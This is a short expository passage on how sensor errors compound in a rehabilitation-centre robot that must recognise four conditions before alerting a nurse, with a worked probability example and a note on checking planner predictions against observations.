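Sensors add another source of error. Under the exercise rule, the robot in the rehabilitation centre alerts the nurse only when four conditions hold. If it recognises each condition correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right in about 81% (0.95⁴) of the cases in which it should call the nurse, even if the program applies the rule perfectly.

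Comparing the planner's predictions with what the robot observes can catch some of these errors. A scale on the tray would show that the medicine was gone, but someone would still have to write a rule for what the robot should do next.
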